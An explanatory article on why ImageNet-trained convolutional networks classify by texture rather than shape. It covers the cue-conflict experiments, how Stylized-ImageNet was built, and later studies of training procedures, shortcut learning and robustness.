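# Stylized-ImageNet and the texture bias of ImageNet-trained image classifiers

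## How did the researchers test whether networks go by shape or by texture?

In 2018, vision researchers at the University of Tübingen made a picture with the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People see a cat. ResNet-50, a neural network widely used to recognise objects in photographs, gave it a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next guesses were an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan. The network had produced the same three guesses, in the same order, for a plain patch of elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used this picture and about 1,200 others like it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to argue that such networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, whereas people go by shape. The paper also introduced Stylized-ImageNet, a collection of repainted photos from which a network can learn to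 use shape instead.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes a picture through successive layers of small learned filters, each applied across the whole picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Filters in the first layers cover only a few pixels, while deeper filters work on the output of earlier ones and so cover larger regions. The last layer turns the result into a probability for every class. Training adjusts the filters until the network labels its training photographs well. These photographs came from ImageNet, a labelled collection with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds.

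Baker, Lu and colleagues point out in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) that this kind of training rewards a network for giving the right label, whichever property of the image it uses. In natural photographs shape and texture nearly always agree, since a cat-shaped thing has cat fur. A network could therefore classify photographs accurately using either cue, and an experimenter who wants to know which one it uses has to separate the two.

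### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

The usual account in 2018 was that a CNN recognizes an object by building up its shape. In this account, early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and late layers combine parts into a car. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and quote a 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as an example of it.

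The idea that networks recognise objects by shape had experimental support. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, gave three CNNs drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in grey and as solid silhouettes. The networks correctly named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings. Their accuracy fell by about 15 points on the grey drawings and by about 30 more on the silhouettes, but was still far above chance. People also found the silhouettes much harder, though they did better than the networks. In a second experiment, with nine invented shapes, the upper layers of the networks grouped the shapes as people do, by whether they were spiky, smooth or cubic, and much less by their overall proportions. These experiments show that the networks contain information about shape, but not how much they rely on it when texture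 is also available.

Other findings suggested that networks rely on texture. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, on "texturised" photographs, which keep the local patterns of the original but scramble their arrangement. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people had great difficulty with many of the same images. Brendel and Bethge also built BagNets, networks that process an image only in small, separate patches. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among the top five predictions 87.6% of the time. Evidently a network can do well on ImageNet without using information about how the parts of an object fit together. Geirhos and colleagues went further and hypothesised that texture matters more than global shape in the decisions of ordinary CNNs.

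### Taking the texture away

The simplest test is to remove texture from an image and see whether a network still recognises the object. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten in each of 16 everyday categories such as airplane, bear, bottle, cat, elephant and truck. They then made three altered copies of each photograph: one in greyscale, one showing the object as a black silhouette, and one showing only the lines found by a standard edge detector. They had to check the silhouettes by hand, because software cannot distinguish parts of an object that should be filled in, such as a car wheel, from real holes, such as the one in a doughnut.

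People and networks recognised nearly all the colour and greyscale objects. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. These results fit the texture hypothesis, but they could also arise because the networks had seen only photographs. CNNs cope badly with any large change in the statistics of their input, and a line drawing differs from a photograph in far more than its lack of texture, so these tests cannot separate the two explanations.

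### Making a cue-conflict image

The researchers therefore used images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The class a viewer picks indicates which cue influenced the choice more. Critics have since asked whether these images also have the unfamiliarity problem, but the images do at least have colour, shading and surface detail throughout.

Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline. They define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere in it. Fur and skin qualify, and so does a wall of bottles, though not a single bottle, because any part of the wall looks much like any other. This definition let the group find textures even for man-made objects, and they gathered 48 textures, three per category. They kept only objects and textures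 that all four of their test networks classified correctly, and replaced any that failed. A texture that a network could not recognise by itself would have been useless for testing whether the network goes by shape or by texture.

The researchers combined the two source images using style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and surface patterns of another while keeping the first image's layout. They used the version from *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016), which relies on VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN already trained to recognise objects.

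To combine the cat with the elephant skin, the program first runs the cat photograph through VGG-19 and stores the feature maps of one fairly deep layer. At that depth, the maps still record which things are in the picture and where, but they no longer determine the exact pixels. The program uses these maps as the target for the new image's layout.

The target for texture has to ignore position, since a texture is the same everywhere. In 2015 Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, had found a description with this property: record which filters respond together, and discard where they do so. Write $F^l_{ik}$ for the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$. For every pair of filters $i$ and $j$, multiply their responses at each position and add up the products:

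$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik}\,F^l_{jk}$$

The resulting table of numbers is the layer's Gram matrix. Suppose one filter responds to dark creases and another to pale grey patches, and that over four positions their responses are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 1. Their entry in the matrix is 2, because both respond at two of the positions. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters leaves the entry at 2. The matrix therefore records that creases and grey patches occur together in elephant skin, but not where the elephant's ear was. The program computes Gram matrices for the skin image in several layers to cover both fine and coarse patterns.

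It then starts a third image from random noise, runs that through VGG-19 too, and measures how far the image is from each target:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{content}} + \beta\,L_{\text{style}}$$

$L_{\text{content}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between the feature maps of the new image and those of the cat. $L_{\text{style}}$ is the same sum for the Gram matrices of the new image and of the skin. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total of the two, changes the pixels to reduce it, and repeats. The network's filters stay fixed. After enough rounds, the noise becomes an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin.

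The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matter because usually no image satisfies both targets exactly. Too much weight on style leaves the cat hardly visible in the texture, while too much on content leaves the photograph almost unaltered. This compromise is probably one reason many of the finished images were hard to recognise, for people as well as for networks.

The researchers could have made 7,680 images from their 160 objects and 48 textures. They made 1,280, the number one person can get through in a session, by drawing five random pairings for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category. They left 80 of these images out of the scoring because the shape and texture categories match (a bicycle with bicycle texture, for example). Anyone who reuses the images has to leave out the same 80, because TensorFlow's public copy of the set, *geirhos_conflict_stimuli*, still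 contains all 1,280.

### What the observers and the networks did

Ten people took part in the cue-conflict experiment, sitting in a dark cabin with their heads on a chin rest. In each trial, they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then briefly saw an image, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons in a four-by-four grid. Without favouring shape or texture, the researchers asked them to choose the object they saw, or guess, and told them that "there is no right or wrong answer".

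The method follows *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). Showing each image briefly and following it with noise limits, as far as a behavioural experiment can, the influence of the brain's many feedback connections, which run from later stages of processing to earlier ones. This makes the comparison fairer, because information in a standard CNN travels only from the image to the answer. The 16 categories come from the same study. People naturally say "dog" where ImageNet has "German shepherd", so the researchers used WordNet, an existing dictionary of word relations, to group ImageNet's fine classes under everyday names.

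The main text of the texture paper gives 300 milliseconds as the time each image stayed on the screen, but the appendix gives 200. The appendix figure is more likely to be right because it fits the stated totals of 2.2 seconds per trial and 47 minutes for 1,280 trials, and it matches the time used in the earlier study.

Before the experiment, observers practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so observers could not learn from the beeps which to follow. Across the paper's nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

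The researchers tested four ImageNet-trained CNNs on the same images: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. AlexNet, which has eight layers, had started the widespread move to deep learning in object recognition, and the other three are deeper. The researchers mapped each network's output to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

### Shape bias, and the result

The score is a simple ratio. Count the conflict images that a viewer assigned to the class of their shape, count those assigned to the class of their texture, and ignore the rest:

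$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias ranges from 0% for a viewer who always goes by texture to 100% for one who always goes by shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 chose the shape class for 11.7% of the 1,200 conflict images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The network picked some third class for the remaining 40% or so, roughly 480 images, which don't affect the score.

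The original experiment gave these results:

| Viewer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The gap between people and networks is very large, beyond any reasonable margin of error. The networks also differ a good deal from one another. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 can fairly be called "strongly biased towards texture", but AlexNet is not far from an even split between shape and texture.

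The exact percentages also depend on the trained network. Hermann and colleagues' AlexNet scored 28.2% on the same images, well below the original AlexNet's 42.9%, and their VGG-16 scored 11.2%. The finding still holds, because each of these networks falls on the texture side of 50% and AlexNet still scores higher than VGG-16. But a difference of a few points between two networks is not strong evidence that their biases differ.

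### Controls

The human result might depend on how observers understood the task, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new groups of ten. Observers told to ignore texture and click on the shape produced almost exactly the same data as those with neutral instructions. Observers told to ignore shape and click on the texture were slower, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds against 828, and they still leaned substantially towards shape. Since people recognised nearly all of the textures when shown alone, they seem to find it very hard to disregard an object's shape even when they are trying to.

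The researchers also checked whether the texture bias was due to their choice of four networks or to ImageNet. A very deep network (ResNet-152), a very wide one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet) all showed the bias. So did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different large collection of labelled photographs, and its results were much like those of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. This shows that the bias is not specific to ImageNet, but Open Images may well reward the use of texture for the same reasons ImageNet does.

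The remaining control checked whether the results depended on style transfer. The researchers used the black silhouettes to cut shapes out of the texture images, so that an object's outline enclosed a flat piece of another class's texture. They rotated the textures to ten different angles for variety and tested 32 people. The people again went by shape, while the networks still showed a texture bias, but a weaker one. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in them than in images made with style transfer.

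Baker and colleagues had meanwhile run a very similar test independently. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball or an airplane with otter fur, and compared the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to the two classes. The texture class received the higher probability in 23 images and the shape class in 17. Shape scored higher for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. The network's first guess was the shape class in five images and the texture class in four, so in the other 31 it rated some other class above both. VGG-19 thus had only a slight overall preference for texture on these cut-out images, whereas the lopsided percentages in the table come from images made by style transfer.

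## What is Stylized-ImageNet, and what changed when a network was trained on it?

The networks in these tests had learned from photographs in which texture is nearly always a good clue to the class. If that is why they rely on texture, a network trained on images with uninformative textures should behave differently. Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) to test this. It has the same images and labels as ImageNet, but each image is redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ring-tailed lemur, for example, roughly keeps its outline, but the texture of its fur is replaced by that of the painting.

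### How the researchers made the dataset

The paintings came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 artworks on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. For each photograph in ImageNet's training and validation sets, a program picked one painting at random, cut the largest possible square from it, shrank the square to 224 pixels a side and transferred its style to the photograph.

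The program could pick the same painting more than once. With 1.3 million training images, it used each painting about 16 times on average, for unrelated classes. A class has roughly 1,300 training images, so a network trained on SIN gets lemurs in hundreds of different styles, none of which helps to identify a lemur. Style transfer also changes the colours, so colour doesn't help much either.

Geirhos explains in *Stylized ImageNet*, the dataset's code repository, that SIN can replace ImageNet in a training program without further changes. The repository provides the code but not the full set of images, so users must generate their own copy, which takes up 134 GB. A smaller, ready-made version with 16 classes is available for testing.

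The style transfer method is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. AdaIN first runs the photograph and the painting through the early layers of VGG-19. For each filter, it then calculates the mean $\mu$ of the responses over all positions and their standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. If $x$ is the photograph's feature map and $y$ the painting's, the new feature map is

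$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

The fraction removes the photograph's mean and standard deviation, and the rest of the formula replaces them with the painting's. Suppose a filter detects thick brushstrokes, and its responses at four positions in the photograph are 1, 0, 1, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. In the painting, which is full of such strokes, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The formula turns the photograph's responses into 6, 2, 6, 2. They are now as strong and as varied as the painting's, but the high values are still in the same positions, so the photograph's layout survives.

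A second network, the decoder, turns the altered feature maps back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, and it can handle styles it was not trained on. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much the altered maps replace the photograph's original ones. Geirhos and colleagues set it to 1, which replaces the originals completely.

Speed was one of two reasons for using AdaIN instead of the slower method that had produced the cue-conflict images. Huang and Belongie measured about 14 seconds per small image for the slower method and 0.027 seconds for AdaIN. At those speeds, one graphics card would take about seven months to convert ImageNet's training images with the slower method and about ten hours with AdaIN.

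The other reason was that a network trained and tested on images from the same style transfer method might score well because it had adapted to that method's peculiarities. Using two methods reduces this risk but does not remove it, since both use VGG-19's feature maps.

### Checking that texture no longer suffices

Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to test whether SIN makes texture useless. BagNets process only small patches of an image, so they should do badly if the patches contain no useful texture. The researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and BagNets with three patch sizes on SIN, and compared them with versions trained on ImageNet. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's first five guesses.

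| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on SIN | Trained and tested on SIN | Trained on SIN, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

SIN is harder than ImageNet for every network, but accuracy drops more for networks that use smaller patches. ResNet-50 falls by 14 points, from 92.9% to 79.0%, while the BagNet with 9-pixel patches falls by 60 points, from 70.0% to 10.0%. Repainting the images evidently destroyed much of the information in small patches.

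Larger shapes help a network greatly on SIN, but it can get about half of the images right, by the top-5 measure, without them. The BagNet that uses 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the picture, reaches 48.9%, where guessing would give 0.5%. Some local information must survive the repainting, probably local shape such as the curve of a beak or the edge of a wheel. Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that SIN forces a network to combine information from distant parts of the image is therefore a little too strong.

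A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reaches only 16.4% accuracy on SIN, while one trained on SIN reaches 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Training on the repainted images apparently teaches a network things that are also useful for photographs, but much of what it learns from photographs is useless once the textures change.

Only the paper's appendix mentions that all the networks trained on SIN started from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting from scratch. The 82.6% might therefore include some knowledge left over from the earlier training. The BagNet results suggest that little was left. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on photographs before training on SIN and 10.9% afterward. If training on SIN erased that much from the BagNet, it probably erased a good deal from ResNet-50 too. The paper gives no figure for a network trained from scratch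 on SIN alone.

### The change in shape bias

On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on SIN. In many of the 16 categories, its shape bias was close to that of humans. AlexNet and VGG-16 also became more shape-biased after training on SIN.

The ResNet-50 trained on SIN also assigned texture-filled silhouettes to their shape class more often than the one trained on ImageNet. These images involve no style transfer, so familiarity with stylised pictures can't fully explain the change. The change also shows that ResNet-50's design does not prevent it from relying mainly on shape.

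### Four ways of training

The second half of the paper's title claims that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared four ResNet-50s:

- The baseline was a standard network trained on ImageNet.
- The SIN-only network had 60 further passes through SIN.
- The mixed network had 45 passes through SIN and ImageNet combined, a set twice the size of either.
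- The fine-tuned network, which they named Shape-ResNet, was the mixed network after 60 more passes through ImageNet alone.

They measured three things besides shape bias. The first was top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only the network's first guess. For the second, they built each network into Faster R-CNN, a system that draws boxes around objects, and tested it on the Pascal VOC 2007 photo collection. The score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough.

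The third measure was mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, a test set of ImageNet photographs degraded by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. For each kind, the network's error is expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's, and mCE is the average, so lower is better. Dan Hendrycks, one of the test's two creators, supplied these results.

The paper gives the shape bias of the baseline and the SIN-only network, but not of the other two. The shape-bias column below therefore uses later measurements of all four from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024). Their accuracy figures for the three networks trained with SIN match the original ones to two decimal places, so they evidently tested the same networks.

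| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Pascal VOC mAP50 | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (baseline) | 21% | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| SIN only | 81% | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet mixed | 35% | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Mixed, then fine-tuned on ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 20% | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The SIN-only network is the only one of these networks with a strong shape bias, but it does no better than the baseline on any of the three measures, and its accuracy is 16 points lower. Only the two networks trained on both kinds of image improved on the baseline, and both are still biased towards texture. Shape-ResNet has almost the same shape bias as the baseline.

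Gavrikov and Keuper's other measurements help explain this. On a 16-class set of stylised images, the mixed network scored 91.0%, as high as the SIN-only network, compared with 37.1% for the baseline. So the mixed network could recognise objects without their textures, but it still tended to classify by texture when an image contained a usable one. Fine-tuning on ImageNet then removed most of its ability to do without texture, and the resulting Shape-ResNet scored only 45.0%.

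#### Accuracy

Shape-ResNet's accuracy is 0.59 points above the baseline's, or about 300 more correct answers on the 50,000 validation images. The two networks have nearly the same shape bias, so that cannot explain the difference, but extra training might. Shape-ResNet was trained for the equivalent of 150 more passes through an ImageNet-sized dataset than the baseline, and the paper has no comparison network trained for as long on ordinary photographs.

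Later results show how much the training procedure matters. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 that reached 80.34% accuracy with an improved procedure and no stylised images, and its shape bias was only 17%. Across their 48 differently trained ResNet-50s, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell as shape bias rose. Hermann and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they compared the SIN-only and mixed networks with their own. In the body of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues write that SIN "may be a useful data augmentation", meaning a way to add variety to the training images. That claim is more cautious than the paper's title, and the evidence supports it better.

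#### Object detection

Detection improved more, from 70.7 to 75.1. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape helps because the box around an object has to fit its outline. But the SIN-only network scored 70.6, no better than the baseline, and fine-tuning raised the mixed network's score while lowering its shape bias.

The explanation could still be partly right. Faster R-CNN uses a network's internal features rather than its predicted class, and these features may contain shape information that has little effect on the prediction. The SIN-only network may also have weaker features in general, which would hide any benefit from shape. The paper does not test either possibility.

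#### Robustness

The evidence for the title's claim is strongest on robustness. The mixed network's mCE is 7.4 points better than the baseline's, and it improved on 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption, none of which it had been trained on. It did slightly worse on the other two, zoom blur and changes in brightness.

The SIN-only network's average combines very different results across kinds of corruption. The network beat the baseline on ten of the fifteen kinds, including all three kinds of noise, though the difference was tiny on fog and frost. It did worse on the other five: defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness and JPEG compression. Its error score on brightness was 79.0, compared with 56.6 for the baseline.

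Much of this deficit probably arises because the SIN-only network makes far more mistakes even on clean photographs, and mCE includes mistakes a network would make without any corruption. By Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, the baseline's accuracy fell from 76.2% on clean images to 41.1% on a version of ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions, a loss of 35 points, while the SIN-only network's fell from 60.2% to 39.8%, a loss of 20. The SIN-only network is therefore clearly more robust than the baseline if robustness means losing less accuracy when images are corrupted, but slightly less robust if it means classifying more of the corrupted images correctly.

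The SIN-only network did better in separate tests, which used the 16 everyday categories and distortions from the group's earlier study. The distortions included random noise, reduced contrast, filters that remove either coarse or fine detail, and "eidolon" distortions, which displace small parts of the picture. The network was more accurate than the baseline on almost all of them and came close to human accuracy.

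The better result may be partly because confusing two dog breeds does not count as an error when the correct answer is just "dog". On undistorted images in this test, the SIN-only network was only a few points behind the baseline, so it had a much smaller gap to close.

Blur, which removes fine detail, was the only distortion that affected the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet more than the baseline. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. The ImageNet-C results fit this explanation, since the network did worse than the baseline on three of the four kinds of blur.

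Gavrikov and Keuper found that it also classified drawings better than the baseline did, despite being much worse on photographs. It correctly classified 30.1% of a large set of hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, against 24.1% for the baseline. A preference for shape would plausibly help with sketches, which have no photographic texture.

The link between shape bias and robustness is less certain for noise and weather, because training on SIN also exposes a network to tens of thousands of painting styles. That variety might make the network more robust whether or not it comes to prefer shape. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, partly by applying painting styles to edge drawings.

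## Why do these networks favour texture, and does a shape preference make them robust?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias to the training data, because the same ResNet-50 design favoured texture after training on ImageNet and shape after training on SIN. But SIN is an extreme case, with hardly any useful texture to learn. Texture might still be easier for CNNs to learn than shape, which would lead them to rely on it whenever a dataset offers both.

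Hermann and colleagues tested whether the design of these networks favours texture by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflict. Some copies of each network had to learn the shape labels and others the texture labels. If the design favours texture, the copies learning texture should do better or need fewer examples.

The fairest of their three image sets consisted of Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter. The psychologist David Navon introduced them in the 1970s to study how people see wholes and parts. The large letter is the shape and the small ones are the texture, so the two tasks differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training, so texture was no easier to learn than shape on these images. Shape may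 still be harder to learn from photographs, because a cat's outline changes with its pose, while a large E keeps much the same outline wherever it appears.

### What in the training produces the bias

The texture bias comes partly from random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training. The training program usually takes a random crop covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to a standard square. A small crop of a cat contains plenty of fur but little of the outline, which makes shape a less dependable clue than texture.

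When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead of random crops, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. The shape bias of two other networks rose by about five points each. But all four networks still favoured texture, and their accuracy on ImageNet fell by between 3 and 9 points.

The researchers also altered the appearance of the photographs, reasoning that people see objects in much more varied light than photographers usually choose. They applied each alteration to a random half of the training images. Noise had the largest effect of any single alteration, raising ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, while colour distortion and blur each raised it to about 25%. Rotating the pictures by quarter turns made no difference.

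They then added the changes one at a time. Each row of this table includes all the changes above it, and the last three columns give top-1 accuracy.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches | SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
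| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + alterations to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + 270 passes through the data instead of 90 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The final network favours shape even though it was not trained on any stylised images. Its shape bias is still well below the human 95.9%, and its ImageNet accuracy is 5.5 points lower than the standard network's. Nearly all of that loss comes from the last three steps. Colour distortion, blur and noise together almost double the shape bias while lowering accuracy by 0.7 points.

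Most of the improvement in the sketch column comes from colour distortion, the first change. Between the noise step and the last row, shape bias rises by 26 points, but accuracy on sketches rises by less than one point. If shape bias caused the improvement, the later steps should have helped much more.

The labels may also contribute to the texture bias. A network trained to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds has to use differences in their coats, since many breeds have similar outlines. Hermann and colleagues tested this with training methods that don't use class labels at first. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar internal representations of differently altered copies of the same photograph, gave 37.0%. But a network trained on ordinary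 labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the absence of labels.

Changing the architecture had smaller or less consistent effects. Replacing all of ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, a mechanism that weights nearby positions according to their content, left the shape bias at about 20%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Overall, the results support the view that the data matter most, if "data" includes how the training program crops and alters the photographs. The photographs themselves were the same 1.3 million for every network in the table above.

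### Shape information that the decision ignores

A network that classifies the cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still contain information about the cat's shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze two ImageNet-trained networks and trained a linear classifier to predict either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image from the activity in a given layer. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

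From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. Shape was therefore easier to decode than texture, even though AlexNet itself mostly classifies by texture. Just before ResNet-50's final pooling step, the classifier's accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape accuracy fell in the last stages of both networks, so these stages apparently discard some shape information.

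Mummadi and colleagues found something similar using a different method. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained it on stylised images, changing only the numbers that rescale and shift its feature maps and leaving the filters as they were. The network then gave the shape answer for 130 of 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. The filters must already have been detecting shape, and the retraining only had to give those signals more weight.

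### Texture as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) offered a general explanation for why a network would ignore information it already has. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. Researchers normally split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so a clue that works on one set also works on the other, and the test cannot expose the shortcut.

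Their simplest example is a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons are smaller, and nothing in those pictures indicates that shape is the intended clue. A CNN would not have made this mistake because it applies the same filters everywhere. A network's design can therefore rule out some shortcuts.

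The paper uses the cat with elephant skin as its example of a shortcut that arises from how networks learn to classify. If fur distinguishes cats from everything else in the dataset, training does little to make the network combine fur with ears, legs and outline, or learn what a whole cat is like.

Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters were spread out to cover larger regions, which favours shape. They retrained only the last layer for each of six small image collections. The shape-biased network was 3.1 points better on sketches and 2.1 points better on silhouettes, but its accuracy on dog breeds was 45.0%, against 71.5% for the standard network. Texture is a legitimate clue to a dog's breed, and quite possibly the best one.

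### Separating shape from varied styles

The shortcut account predicts that a network relying on texture will fail when something such as noise or blur disturbs the texture, and that a network relying on shape should be more robust. The mixed network improved on corrupted images, but the variety of painting styles could also explain that.

Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps to distinguish between the two explanations. Edge maps are black-and-white line drawings that keep an object's shape but have no texture or variety of style. If a preference for shape produces robustness, training on edge maps should make networks more robust.

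The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes, about 25,800 training photographs and an 18-layer ResNet. Most networks trained first on one kind of altered image, then on those images together with ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, which makes the comparison fairer than the original one with the SIN-only network.

On the 400 cue-conflict images whose shape belonged to one of the 20 classes, the plain network gave 63 shape answers, the stylised network 144 and the edge network 155. For the robustness comparison, the researchers used an edge network whose feature maps had their means and standard deviations repeatedly replaced with random numbers while it learned from ordinary photographs, much as AdaIN replaces them with a painting's. This raised its shape answers to 193.

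The next table gives results on corrupted images, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. The answers are counts from the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes, and the shape bias is the usual ratio, calculated from them.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
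| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend of stylised edge maps and photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers, which makes the edge network more shape-biased than the stylised one. Using the ratio of shape to texture answers reverses the order, because the stylised network gave only two texture answers. The comparison between these two networks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

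Two other comparisons give the same result on either measure. The network trained on edge maps had a much stronger shape preference than the plain network, but was 2.7 points less accurate on corrupted images. The blend had the highest accuracy of all, although it gave fewer shape answers than the stylised network and had a lower ratio.

Applying painting styles to the edge maps raised accuracy on corrupted images from 62.0% to 71.8%. Photographs restyled after other photographs from the same 20 classes, rather than after paintings, gave nearly the same benefit. This suggests that the benefit comes from variety. A network that sees the same objects in many styles learns to ignore changes in appearance, including those caused by noise or fog. The blend may do best because it still looks fairly similar to a photograph.

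#### What the small study leaves open

Twenty assorted classes, including a teapot, a scorpion and only one breed of dog, are much easier to separate than a thousand. The researchers repeated part of the work with 200 classes. In that test, the network trained on edge maps and then on stylised photographs gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs alone, but was less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%). The test did not include the blend or a network trained on edge maps without styles.

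With 20 classes and three other architectures, including ResNet-50, edge maps again did not improve average robustness. The blend's small lead over stylised photographs disappeared, so only the broader finding, that a network can be about as robust with much less shape bias, seems secure.

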